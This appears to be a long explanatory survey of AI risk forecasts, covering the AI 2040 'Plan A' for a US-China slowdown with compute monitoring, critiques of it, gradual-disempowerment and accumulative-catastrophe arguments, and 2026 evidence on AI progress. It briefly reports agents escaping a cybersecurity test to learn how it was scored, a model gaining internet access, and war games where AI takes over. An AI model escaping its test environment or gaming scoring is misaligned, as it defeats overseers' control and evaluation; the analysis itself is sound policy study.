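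The scenario's record on 2026 is mixed. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that it correctly foresaw coding agents taking over early in the year. It also included the controversial prediction that the length of tasks AI can do would grow faster than exponentially. In July Kokotajlo thought this was happening but could not be sure, because METR's tests had become too easy. METR's new tests in November gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months, roughly half the long-run figure of seven months METR published in 2025.

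Other parts of the story have gone differently. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that AI systems had misbehaved more seriously than they do in the story's version of 2026. The worst example came in July, when OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. The interviewer described this as a search for the test's answer key, but METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Government has done better than Kokotajlo expected. In the story the leading company captures the White House, whereas the Trump administration, which had opposed almost all AI regulation, stopped the deployment of an Anthropic model because it feared that users could get round the safeguards. No real company has OpenBrain's lead either, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models close to the frontier.

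The decisive steps are set in 2027 and are still untested. The early successes suggest that the authors are good at predicting what AI will be able to do a year or so ahead, but they don't show that automated research would accelerate as sharply as assumed in the table above.

### What AI 2040 recommends

Both endings of *AI 2027* are bad, and the AI Futures Project spent the following year working out what it would prefer. It published the result, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. The named authors are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. *AI 2040* presents a proposal called Plan A as a year-by-year story in which the American government makes good choices and every other government follows its own interests. The plan is a recommendation, and the rest of the story is the authors' prediction of what would happen if governments followed it.

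In the story, AI dominates the American election of 2028, and the new president has several options. The government could let the companies race or try to stop AI development altogether. It could slow the companies by a few months, using up America's lead over China, and could also sabotage Chinese projects to make the lead last longer. Plan A is a deal with China to slow down together, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

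The two governments agree to ban rapid self-improvement, so that AI advances at about the pace of recent decades. Companies have to publish how they train their models. This lets outsiders look for dangerous methods and hidden loyalties, and it helps companies in other countries catch up. Each government regulates its own industry and can see what the other is allowing. Within a year or two, most other countries with large AI programmes or chip factories join.

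Under the deal, America would give up its lead in algorithms, which Kokotajlo thinks Chinese spies are probably stealing anyway, and keep its lead in computing power. For China, an enforced tie could be better than losing a race. In July Kokotajlo doubted that Chinese leaders took the risk of losing control of AI seriously, and thought they would refuse a deal as long as they believed that waiting favored them. There has been some change since then. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

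Kokotajlo also argues that the deal should appeal to people who don't fear rogue AI, since a race could leave one president or chief executive in control of an army of superintelligent machines, or frighten other countries into war. Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, are unconvinced. Semafor reported that they dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. But even a modest chance of disaster could justify Plan A if little were lost by waiting.

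### Declaring and checking computing power

The plan assumes the two governments do not trust each other at all. Each declares where its AI chips are and lets the other inspect the sites. This is feasible because around 99 per cent of the computing power useful for AI research is in large data centres, which are hard to hide. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can follow new chips from the factory. They trace existing chips through sales records, and Alexander reports the plan's estimate that they could trace 98.5 per cent.

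The chips then go to two kinds of licensed sites. One kind serves customers, whose conversations stay private, and has monitoring devices that prevent its use for large training runs. The other kind trains new models and publishes logs of its activity. The trained models stay secret so that criminals can't remove their safeguards. The cables out of these buildings are so slow that copying a model through them would take decades.

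Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. A crash programme might take 6 to 18 months. Until then, inspectors could visit the data centres and check by hand that the chips are cold and switched off. This needs no new technology, but it would be very expensive because the idle chips would bring in no revenue.

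The paper also considers a secret Chinese project under a hydroelectric power station, estimating its electricity supply, its smuggled chips and its rate of progress. It estimates that a project using the missing 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo replies that anyone who thinks a small hidden project could do it in two years should be even more worried about the present race, because companies with a hundred times the computing power would then need only months. This is a good argument for wanting a deal, but it doesn't show that the deal would work, since takeoff might be so fast that both the race and the deal end badly.

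To make cheating less attractive, each country can destroy the other's new data centres. Each country's new chips also stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the other. As a cruder safeguard, each builds its new data centres within the other's reach, America in a country such as Mongolia and China in one such as Canada. If the deal collapses, both sides are supposed to fall back to roughly the computing power they had before it.

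### A decade at the level of human experts

In the story, training stops completely for about six months in 2029 while engineers install the monitoring equipment. Progress then resumes slowly, and in the mid-2030s AI matches the best human experts in almost every profession. The governments hold it there for several years. Kokotajlo thinks people could probably control AI at this level even if it were not fully trustworthy, but that they could not do the same with superintelligence.

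In this scenario, society gets little respite from change. The number of AI workers can double once or twice a year, as fast as factories can make chips and robots, and the world economy is growing by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33. Governments find this destabilising and cap growth at one doubling a year by limiting computing power and robots. They sell permits and give the proceeds to citizens. Each citizen's payment starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million by 2035, adjusted for collapsing prices. By 2036–37, only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs.

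Plan A therefore slows takeoff far more than it slows social change. Kokotajlo expects the period to be "very bewildering and scary", and possibly very good. Whether it would count as a soft landing depends on whether institutions replace wages as the main source of income within a few years, which they have never done. Plan A gives only a thin explanation of how politics would manage this, based on the hope that honest AI advisers with a good forecasting record will help voters and politicians choose well.

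Meanwhile, researchers use the time to make AI trustworthy. AI systems from different companies monitor one another, and other systems try to defeat the monitoring so that engineers can strengthen it. Researchers then retrain the models until they seem honest and inspect their workings to check. Nobody can guarantee at this stage that the models will stay honest in every new situation, but an enormous workforce of honest, expert AI researchers could then look for designs that people can prove safe.

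In the story they succeed by about 2040. Governments give AI control over a few final safeguards, such as the power to refuse an unjustified nuclear launch, while people continue to make policy. The AI systems then begin their own intelligence explosion. Alexander writes that the systems should have until 2100 if they need that long to be sure of their safety.

### Why the plan does not stop AI altogether

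The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and proposes forbidding superintelligence until people can develop it safely. By the paper's own account, this would give up America's technological lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

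Kokotajlo thinks a halt would be much better than a race. The main objection is that agreements don't last. Alexander points out that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years after it took effect. If a halt collapsed after 20 years without progress in safety research, the race would start again. Hidden projects would also have had longer to work, and better chips would have made dangerous AI cheaper to build. Kokotajlo says evidence that a halt could hold for decades might change his mind.

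### The authors' odds

Kokotajlo and his co-authors do not expect governments to adopt the plan. In the interview, he said that their individual guesses range from about 5 to 20 per cent for Plan A "or something like it". The range reflects differences between several people's quick estimates, not a statistical margin of error. He put the chance of total catastrophe at "something like 15%" even if governments do adopt the plan, and added that his co-authors differ. Together, the figures imply a chance of between 4 and 17 per cent that the world follows the plan and avoids catastrophe. By comparison, he thinks it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on people if the world stays on its present course.

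The group has also run about 100 war games, in which players take the roles of governments, companies and AI systems. The usual result is a race that leaves AI able to take over. Quite often, a frightening incident leads America and China to agree to switch off their data centres, but usually too late. About ten games began with the two countries already willing to make a deal like Plan A, and these went much better on average, though some still failed. In one, the players limited computing power but did not open research to outsiders, safety research stalled, and a new American administration removed the limits. In another, AI followed instructions, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

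These games are useful for finding ways a plan could fail, but they are weak evidence of how often it would fail, because the organisers wrote the rules and the people playing the AI decided whether the AI was trustworthy.

### Whether monitoring can hold governments to the deal

Instruments can count chips, but officials must still decide whether a discrepancy is a clerical error and whether a company's safety argument is sound, and no device can make a regulator report an embarrassing finding. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that monitoring may reveal a violation but gives neither country a reason to stay in the deal as leaders and the balance of power change. He also points out that the parties would still have to trust the original declarations, the inspectors and the equipment, much of which does not yet exist. *AI 2040: Is it Actually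 a Deal?* (2026) calls the plan half a deal because it explains how governments would see what is happening but has no procedure for deciding what to allow.

Kokotajlo largely accepts the point about judgement. He most fears that regulators will approve a dangerous system by mistake, especially in the early years. He proposes publishing the evidence so that universities, foreign governments and rival companies can challenge a bad decision. Competitors have a strong incentive to find fault with a safety claim. He deliberately left out a formal decision procedure because he expects governments to argue over each case with threats and concessions, at least at first.

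Publication makes an honest mistake easier to catch. It helps much less when everyone can see the danger and a government goes ahead anyway. The plan then relies on the threat to destroy data centres.

### A cheaper method from a small laboratory

Plan A controls large data centres, so it would fail if someone found a way to build superintelligence with modest equipment. Some AI researchers think this is likely. They expect the next big advance to come from people working with small models and publishing what they find, after which thousands of groups around the world could copy it. Plan A might even help the method spread, because it requires companies to publish their research.

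The authors reply that the plan does slow new algorithms. Companies could no longer profit from keeping a discovery secret, so they would have less reason to look for one, and regulators would steer them towards using more computing power to improve AI. Defenders add that most advances so far have been useful only at large scale. Neither reply rules out an exception. Alexander concedes that a deal between distrustful governments becomes impossible once ordinary university equipment is enough to train a dangerous model, which is one reason he wants to finish within a decade or two.

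The commenter quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* has a related worry that millions of expert-level AI systems would produce superintelligence within a few years. To prevent this, the plan would have the systems do approved research under constant supervision. That could work inside the licensed data centres, but the ideas the systems published would be available to everyone outside.

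### What happens if the agreement breaks

Davidson's objection is the most damaging, because it suggests that a broken deal could leave the world worse off than no deal. Plan A restrains software but lets companies keep building data centres, so the world has about 100 times as much computing power in 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. If every tenfold increase makes an explosion five times faster, it would be 25 times faster (5²) in 2033 and about 600 times faster (5⁴) in 2040. An explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. These figures extrapolate far from one rough estimate, but it is hard to dispute that more computing power would make an explosion faster.

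The plan relies on destroying the new data centres if a country cheats, and Forethought's Davidson doubts that anyone would do this. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects retaliation. Under this plan, the country enforcing the rules has to strike first and then lose its own data centres in return. To stop the cheat from rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because the strikes would reduce its computing power from about half of America's to about a tenth. A strike delayed by a few days could come too late.

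Kokotajlo replies that the cost should be enormous, so that nobody uses the threat in a trade dispute. He argues that if other countries let America go ahead because they think the risk is low, the world will at least have had several more years of safety research than in a race. This assumes that those countries judge the risk roughly correctly, but he fears misjudgement more than any other failure.

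Davidson would instead start by banning new data centres and letting software improve slowly. If that deal broke down, companies would need years to build the missing computers. But nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and new kinds of software may be harder to understand than larger versions of today's models. Extra computing power also makes it easier to use a safe but inefficient method. Kokotajlo calls Davidson's approach very reasonable. Davidson's best argument for it is that governments could add data centres later if they needed them, but would find it very hard to tear down existing ones.

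How much this matters depends on the risk of disaster without a deal. If a race would almost certainly end in disaster, a faster explosion can't make things much worse. If the risk is nearer 10 per cent, perhaps because shortages of computing power would have prevented an explosion, a Plan A that breaks down could do a great deal of harm.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have already begun to pause voluntarily for weeks at a time. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some of its training. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it said it had also stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited access to the internet.

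In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the longest delay. The company put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

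The AI Futures Project modelled the six-week training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), and its forecasters' median estimate was that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days. The effect is presumably so small largely because research continues during the delay, both at Anthropic and at competitors that have not agreed to wait. The delay may still be worthwhile for the security work done during it, but it gives the rest of society almost no extra time.

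A rule for the whole American industry would do more. Kokotajlo now thinks Washington should regulate its own companies before it approaches China, partly because Chinese developers copy so much from American ones that slowing the Americans would slow both. He suggests limiting research and training to 20 per cent of each company's computing power, compared with perhaps half today, and guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. Even at the lower figure, six weeks of this would delay AI by about ten days.

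## The case that slow change can also end in breakdown

Slowing AI down gives institutions more time, but AI could keep weakening them meanwhile. Small harms might build up until a shock causes a collapse, or governments and companies might continue to run smoothly while they gradually stop serving people. Neither outcome requires a sudden leap in capability, so both could happen even if AI takes decades to spread, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

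### Small harms and a sudden collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a decisive catastrophe with an accumulative one. In a decisive catastrophe, a single superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster. It can reach almost every other system, and each gain in power makes it harder to stop. In an accumulative catastrophe, many lesser AI systems cause local problems, which spread where one part of society depends on another. Society recovers from some of them but becomes less able to absorb the next. Eventually a modest shock causes a collapse from which it never recovers. (*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "decisive" differently, for any collapse with a clear trigger, even if the underlying weakness built up slowly.)

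AI can weaken a system without doing visible harm. According to *Expert Assessment* (2025), which covers AI's environmental risks, AI connects systems that used to be separate, and reliance on similar technology makes it easier for failures to spread. Suppose a hospital has three backup systems that each fail in one emergency out of ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together in one emergency out of 1,000. If the hospital runs all three on the same AI model, a single flaw could disable them all, perhaps in as many as one emergency out of ten, which is 100 times as often. The staff might notice nothing until an emergency came.

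Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and mass surveillance has spread to democracies. Attackers then use AI to strike power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and people riot. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

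The scenario is a poor test of the hypothesis, because an attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. A better example would be a shock that most countries could survive easily today but not in 2040. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, suggest a smaller trigger. They expect people to give AI systems more and more access and authority under economic and strategic pressure, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability" in which a malfunction could cause people to lose control. Malfunctions would happen occasionally even if researchers solved alignment.

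It is also unclear why the collapse would be permanent, since past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a local crisis can become global, but most of the institutions it disrupted recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

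### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure that needs no shock. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and perhaps even more because institutions depend on people's work. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

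In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy. People spend their wages on what they want, which influences what companies produce. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages and much of that influence. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because ideas that badly harmed the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. Ideas that AI systems create and pass on to one another would not face that limit.

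People could be disempowered without anyone planning it, even if each AI system did exactly what its user asked. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to a faster rival. People could remain rich while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford basic necessities.

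A healthy institution might correct a failing one, as when a government regulates an industry, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that the failing institution can also influence the healthy one. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape policy and public attitudes, and AI companies could do the same with much more money.

### A state that lives on AI revenue

Taxation illustrates the argument. A country might collect £100 billion a year, with £80 billion coming from wages and workers' spending and £20 billion from company profits. If a tenth of its workers lost their jobs, revenue would fall by roughly £8 billion, so even a selfish government would have good reason to pay for schools and hospitals.

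Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. Revenue has doubled to £200 billion, of which £190 billion comes from AI companies and £10 billion from workers. Losing a tenth of the remaining jobs would now cost £1 billion, or 0.5 per cent of revenue, down from 8 per cent twenty years earlier. An AI company that paid a quarter of the industry's taxes would contribute £47.5 billion, nearly five times as much as all workers. A finance minister could neglect the schools with almost no effect on the budget, but would be reluctant to upset that company.

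Citizens would have less leverage outside the tax system too. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* notes that a strike has little force if production depends more on computers and power plants than on employees, though current data do not show that workers have become irrelevant. Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might obey it. People could still vote, but they would have fewer ways to resist a government that ignored the result.

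Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing AI to pay everyone an income, would make citizens dependent on a government that no longer needs their money. The government could reward supporters or threaten to cut off critics.

The nearest real examples are rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and tend to depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, goes too far in claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly prosperous, and their people seem to have comfort without much political influence. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so much seems to depend on the institutions a country starts with. But even an oil state needs human officials and soldiers, while an AI state might need very few.

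*Position* urges governments to pass such a tax now, while they still have a reason to care about workers. The tax would secure revenue but would not preserve citizens' leverage. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* proposes using AI taxes to give everyone a sum to invest, with a law that lets them spend only the returns. This would do more to protect citizens. A government could still confiscate the money, but seizing property that people already own is harder than failing to renew a benefit.

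### Whether the powerful would lose power too

Davidson's main objection is that people would still own the AI. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. Unless AI is misaligned, Davidson expects the drift to end with a small group of shareholders, executives and officials in control. Davidson guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

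Leaders of the main AI companies and governments would have strong reasons to stop short of losing control themselves. There are few of them, and they could ask truthful AI advisers what was happening. Davidson also makes the best case against this view. The group might include hundreds of people who distrust one another, and they might be unable to verify that a rival's AI would keep a promise. Customers might prefer AI that flatters them, so companies might stop selling the truthful kind and come to believe their own advertising. Davidson finds this scenario coherent but not very likely.

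The two outcomes would feel much the same to someone who is neither a head of government nor a large shareholder. The difference matters more for prevention, because if power is passing to identifiable people, competition law, taxation and limits on government surveillance can all restrain them.

Davidson adds that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, so it may be better to work on sudden dangers first. This argument is persuasive while people can still force a response. In the tax example, though, voters would have less leverage by the time they noticed the problem than when it began.

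### The conflict that gradual scenarios leave out

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that people would put up with so much for so long. Jedlička argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team extend current trends and treat society as passive. In their scenarios, feedback only makes the danger worse.

One missing mechanism is how people interpret events. A rumour that a bank is failing can make customers withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Similarly, layoffs that people blame on AI can have political effects even if bad management was the real cause. People who share a grievance may then organise, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, or when American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Skilled professionals may be better at organising than earlier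 displaced workers were, but they could face a rival movement of people whose jobs depend on the AI industry.

Countries with different institutions would develop differently. Early choices can be hard to reverse, as when a British law of 1846 settled a dispute between railway companies over track width. The European Union's labour protections might soften job losses, while China's government can control both AI and public debate about it. Some people will grow attached to AI companions and defend them, and others will resent AI that seems to limit their freedom.

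Jedlička calls the most extreme reaction a "social singularity", a break in social life caused by people expecting superintelligence and strong enough to change how companies and governments build or use AI. It could come years before superintelligence, or prevent it from arriving at all. This is another route to a hard landing, and measures of AI capability would miss it, since fear of a takeoff might break institutions while AI systems were still fairly ordinary.

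The criticism is partly unfair, because Kasirzadeh does allow for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt but think AI surveillance could let a state stop protests before they grew. Jedlička accepts that the Luddites had little lasting effect, that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power, and that the gradual scenarios might hold for a long time before unrest broke out. The paper does not specify when each mechanism would dominate. It gives good reasons to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but conflict could damage institutions as easily as save them.

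### Paths to failure by 2030

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay by Boaz Barak on the blog Windows on Theory, compares the ways things could go wrong. Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, uses 2030 only as an illustrative year and expects a good outcome overall.

| Path | What happens | Barak's view |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | People use AI for a catastrophic cyberattack or weapon | AI should eventually help cyber defenders more than attackers; the balance is less clear for biological weapons |
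| Loss of control | AI disempowers people or harms them on a vast scale | Possible, but warning signs should appear first |
| Concentration of power | A rich elite or an authoritarian government takes over | Voters would resist extreme inequality while democracy lasts, but AI could weaken democracy's safeguards |
| Geopolitical shift | Authoritarian countries gain power over democracies | Democracies need to build more computing and energy capacity, not just slow China down |
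| "Hot mess" | Many smaller failures combine | The likeliest form of a bad outcome |

Barak's "hot mess" resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe, but public reaction plays a much larger part in it. In one example, people blame AI for job losses, and opposition slows the building of data centres. Computing power runs short, so companies reserve it for their most profitable customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The American government panics and bars the public from all new models, so only laboratories and security agencies have the best AI. China stops releasing open models and starts a secret project of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

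Several steps in this chain are attempts to fix a problem. Opponents of data centres want to protect jobs, and the government wants to keep dangerous tools from terrorists. Together, their efforts produce secrecy and a race. Barak prefers narrow restrictions on AI and continued public release. This position also serves his employer's commercial interest, though he writes in a personal capacity. He offers the chain of events as an illustration and does not estimate how likely it is, but it shows how people can notice a danger and still fail to correct it.

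### Voters, courts and competitors

American voters have already pushed back against data centres. In November 2026 they approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting them, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin, 2026) reports an exit poll in which 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent a "major" factor, although other issues such as the economy ranked higher. The backlash came even though Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly every statewide race, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

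This counts against the idea that people will watch passively. But a data centre is a large building that neighbours can see, and it uses a lot of electricity and water. In the survey described in Talking Points Memo, 28 per cent of people asked to explain their views mentioned the environment, and only 13 per cent mentioned a broad distrust of AI or its makers. It would be much harder to campaign against officials who accept AI advice a little more often each year.

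The vote may still affect AI itself. International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short moratoria could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. If the moratoria redirected the industry's plans for long, this would begin to resemble Jedlička's social singularity and would also be an early step in Barak's chain. Sweeping federal regulation, which might deal with the problem more directly, is not expected soon.

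*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* cites a study of 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002, in which Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded that majorities generally lose when they disagree with economic elites or organised interests. The essay infers that institutions were bad at correcting themselves long before modern AI. If so, the finding also complicates Kulveit's argument, because majorities often lost even though the government depended heavily on workers in those years. A state that needs its people may avoid neglecting them completely but still give them little say over policy.

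Courts are likely to be slower than voters. They rule on cases that someone brings, and a ministry that leaves more decisions to AI may not be breaking any law. Barak notes that American courts and legislatures have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive they are supposed to restrain, and proposes giving oversight bodies strong AI of their own. An AI monitor could read every document in an agency, so officials could not hide wrongdoing in large volumes of paperwork.

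Competition corrects some mistakes quickly. A bank whose AI makes bad loans will lose money to one with better AI. But competition doesn't help when the careful firm loses, which is the case that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Countries face the same pressure, since one that limits AI to protect its citizens' influence could fall behind one that does not.

### Early signs of trouble

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of national income, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the complexity of legislation, and how much democratic procedures still influence policy. Labour's share has the clearest baseline because it has been stable. A fall alone would not prove much, since weaker trade unions could also cause one. It would be more worrying if policy also became less responsive to the people losing income.

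Ordinary delegation is easier to reverse than disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence. An institution could run a drill to test whether it can still reverse its own delegation. A tax office is using AI as a tool if it can switch the AI off for a week and work slowly by hand, but it can no longer choose to take the work back once none of its staff remember how to assess a tax return.

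Subramanyam Sahoo models this loss of skill in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), assuming that institutional capacity erodes by 8 per cent a year. At that rate, erosion alone would leave an institution with about 43 per cent of its capacity after ten years. Sahoo also tests rates from 3 to 15 per cent, which would leave 74 to 20 per cent. The range is wide because nobody has measured the rate directly, and regular drills would give much better figures. One study behind the estimate found that people relying on AI lost 10 to 15 per cent of their skill a month, which would compound to a loss of more than 70 per cent in a year.

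Another sign could come from the work people do with AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) considers teams of people and AI that outcompete people working alone because they are faster or more capable, but whose output consistently reflects different values. A newspaper could compare articles written with and without AI to see whether its choice of subjects and its judgements were changing. Some change would be normal with any new tool. It would matter more if the writers disliked the change but could not stop using AI without falling behind their competitors.

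Different signs would be needed to detect the kind of breakdown Kasirzadeh hypothesizes, but Kasirzadeh doesn't specify them or say where the dangerous threshold lies. Ecologists have found that some systems take longer to recover from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. Governments could look for the same pattern in how long hospitals, banks and power companies take to restore service after similar cyberattacks or software faults. One slow recovery would mean little, but if recovery times kept growing in all three while the attacks and faults stayed much the same, it would be hard to explain as ordinary change.

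## Evidence on how fast AI and the economy are changing

AI improved faster in 2026 than in earlier years on most published measures, but its effects on output, productivity and jobs were still small. This evidence does not settle the dispute over pace, because both sides expect economic effects to lag behind AI capabilities for now. The measurements are more useful for testing narrower claims, such as whether AI is already speeding up AI research.

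### The length of task AI can finish

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues defined in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and the horizon is where the curve crosses 50 per cent. A model with a ten-hour horizon may need only minutes to finish a task that takes people ten hours, but it will fail about half of such tasks.

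*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest doubling time, about 3.6 months. Public models in the paper reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At the new rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the older rate of one doubling every seven months.

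Estimates of a single model's time horizon are very uncertain. Lee, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), cites one model whose horizon could plausibly have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. A trend across many models is more reliable, but it depends on METR knowing how long the hardest tasks take people. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. If those estimates were too high, the newest models would look better than they are and the trend would look too steep.

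The tasks are also easier to score than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR has acknowledged: software scores every answer, the model never deals with other agents, and few tasks penalize mistakes. METR's November update therefore added some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

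A plausible cause of this pattern is that developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress accelerated on three of the four measures it examined, and those three mostly test programming and mathematics. So the 3.6-month figure is good evidence about checkable technical work but weak evidence about management, negotiation or choosing a research direction.

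### Success at real work inside the laboratories

Internal records from AI companies show AI performing less well than benchmarks suggest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on real internal tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six to nine hours.

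METR's way of timing people explains some of this gap. Its testers are skilled but new to the particular problem, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster, so a task METR counts as ten hours might take an employee one hour. Adjusting for this still leaves a gap of three or four times. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

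The results look better at a lower standard of reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates that in October agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents did better on these longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March, so the length they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. That is compatible with METR's older rate, and with its newer one if the true increase was nearly fourfold. But staff may have changed which tasks they gave to the agents, so some of the improvement might not come from better models.

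Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time when writing the code that serves models to users. An article in the Russian technology press, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the main ideas behind its latest models. Agents with this record can save researchers a great deal of time but cannot replace them.

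### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure self-improvement. Rodriguez summarises it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on easily measured tasks, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI in research.

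The first conclusion is better supported than the second. Anthropic's index of its models' scores on many tests began rising about twice as fast around October 2025. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause of this change, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Outsiders cannot easily judge between the two accounts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to keep the information from other developers.

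Anthropic was also catching up with the leading companies for part of this period, which a company can do quickly without the whole field moving faster. OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. According to the Russian article, OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's capability index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year in Epoch's own estimate since late 2024. That is only 17 per cent faster, though the two periods overlap, so the comparison may understate the change.

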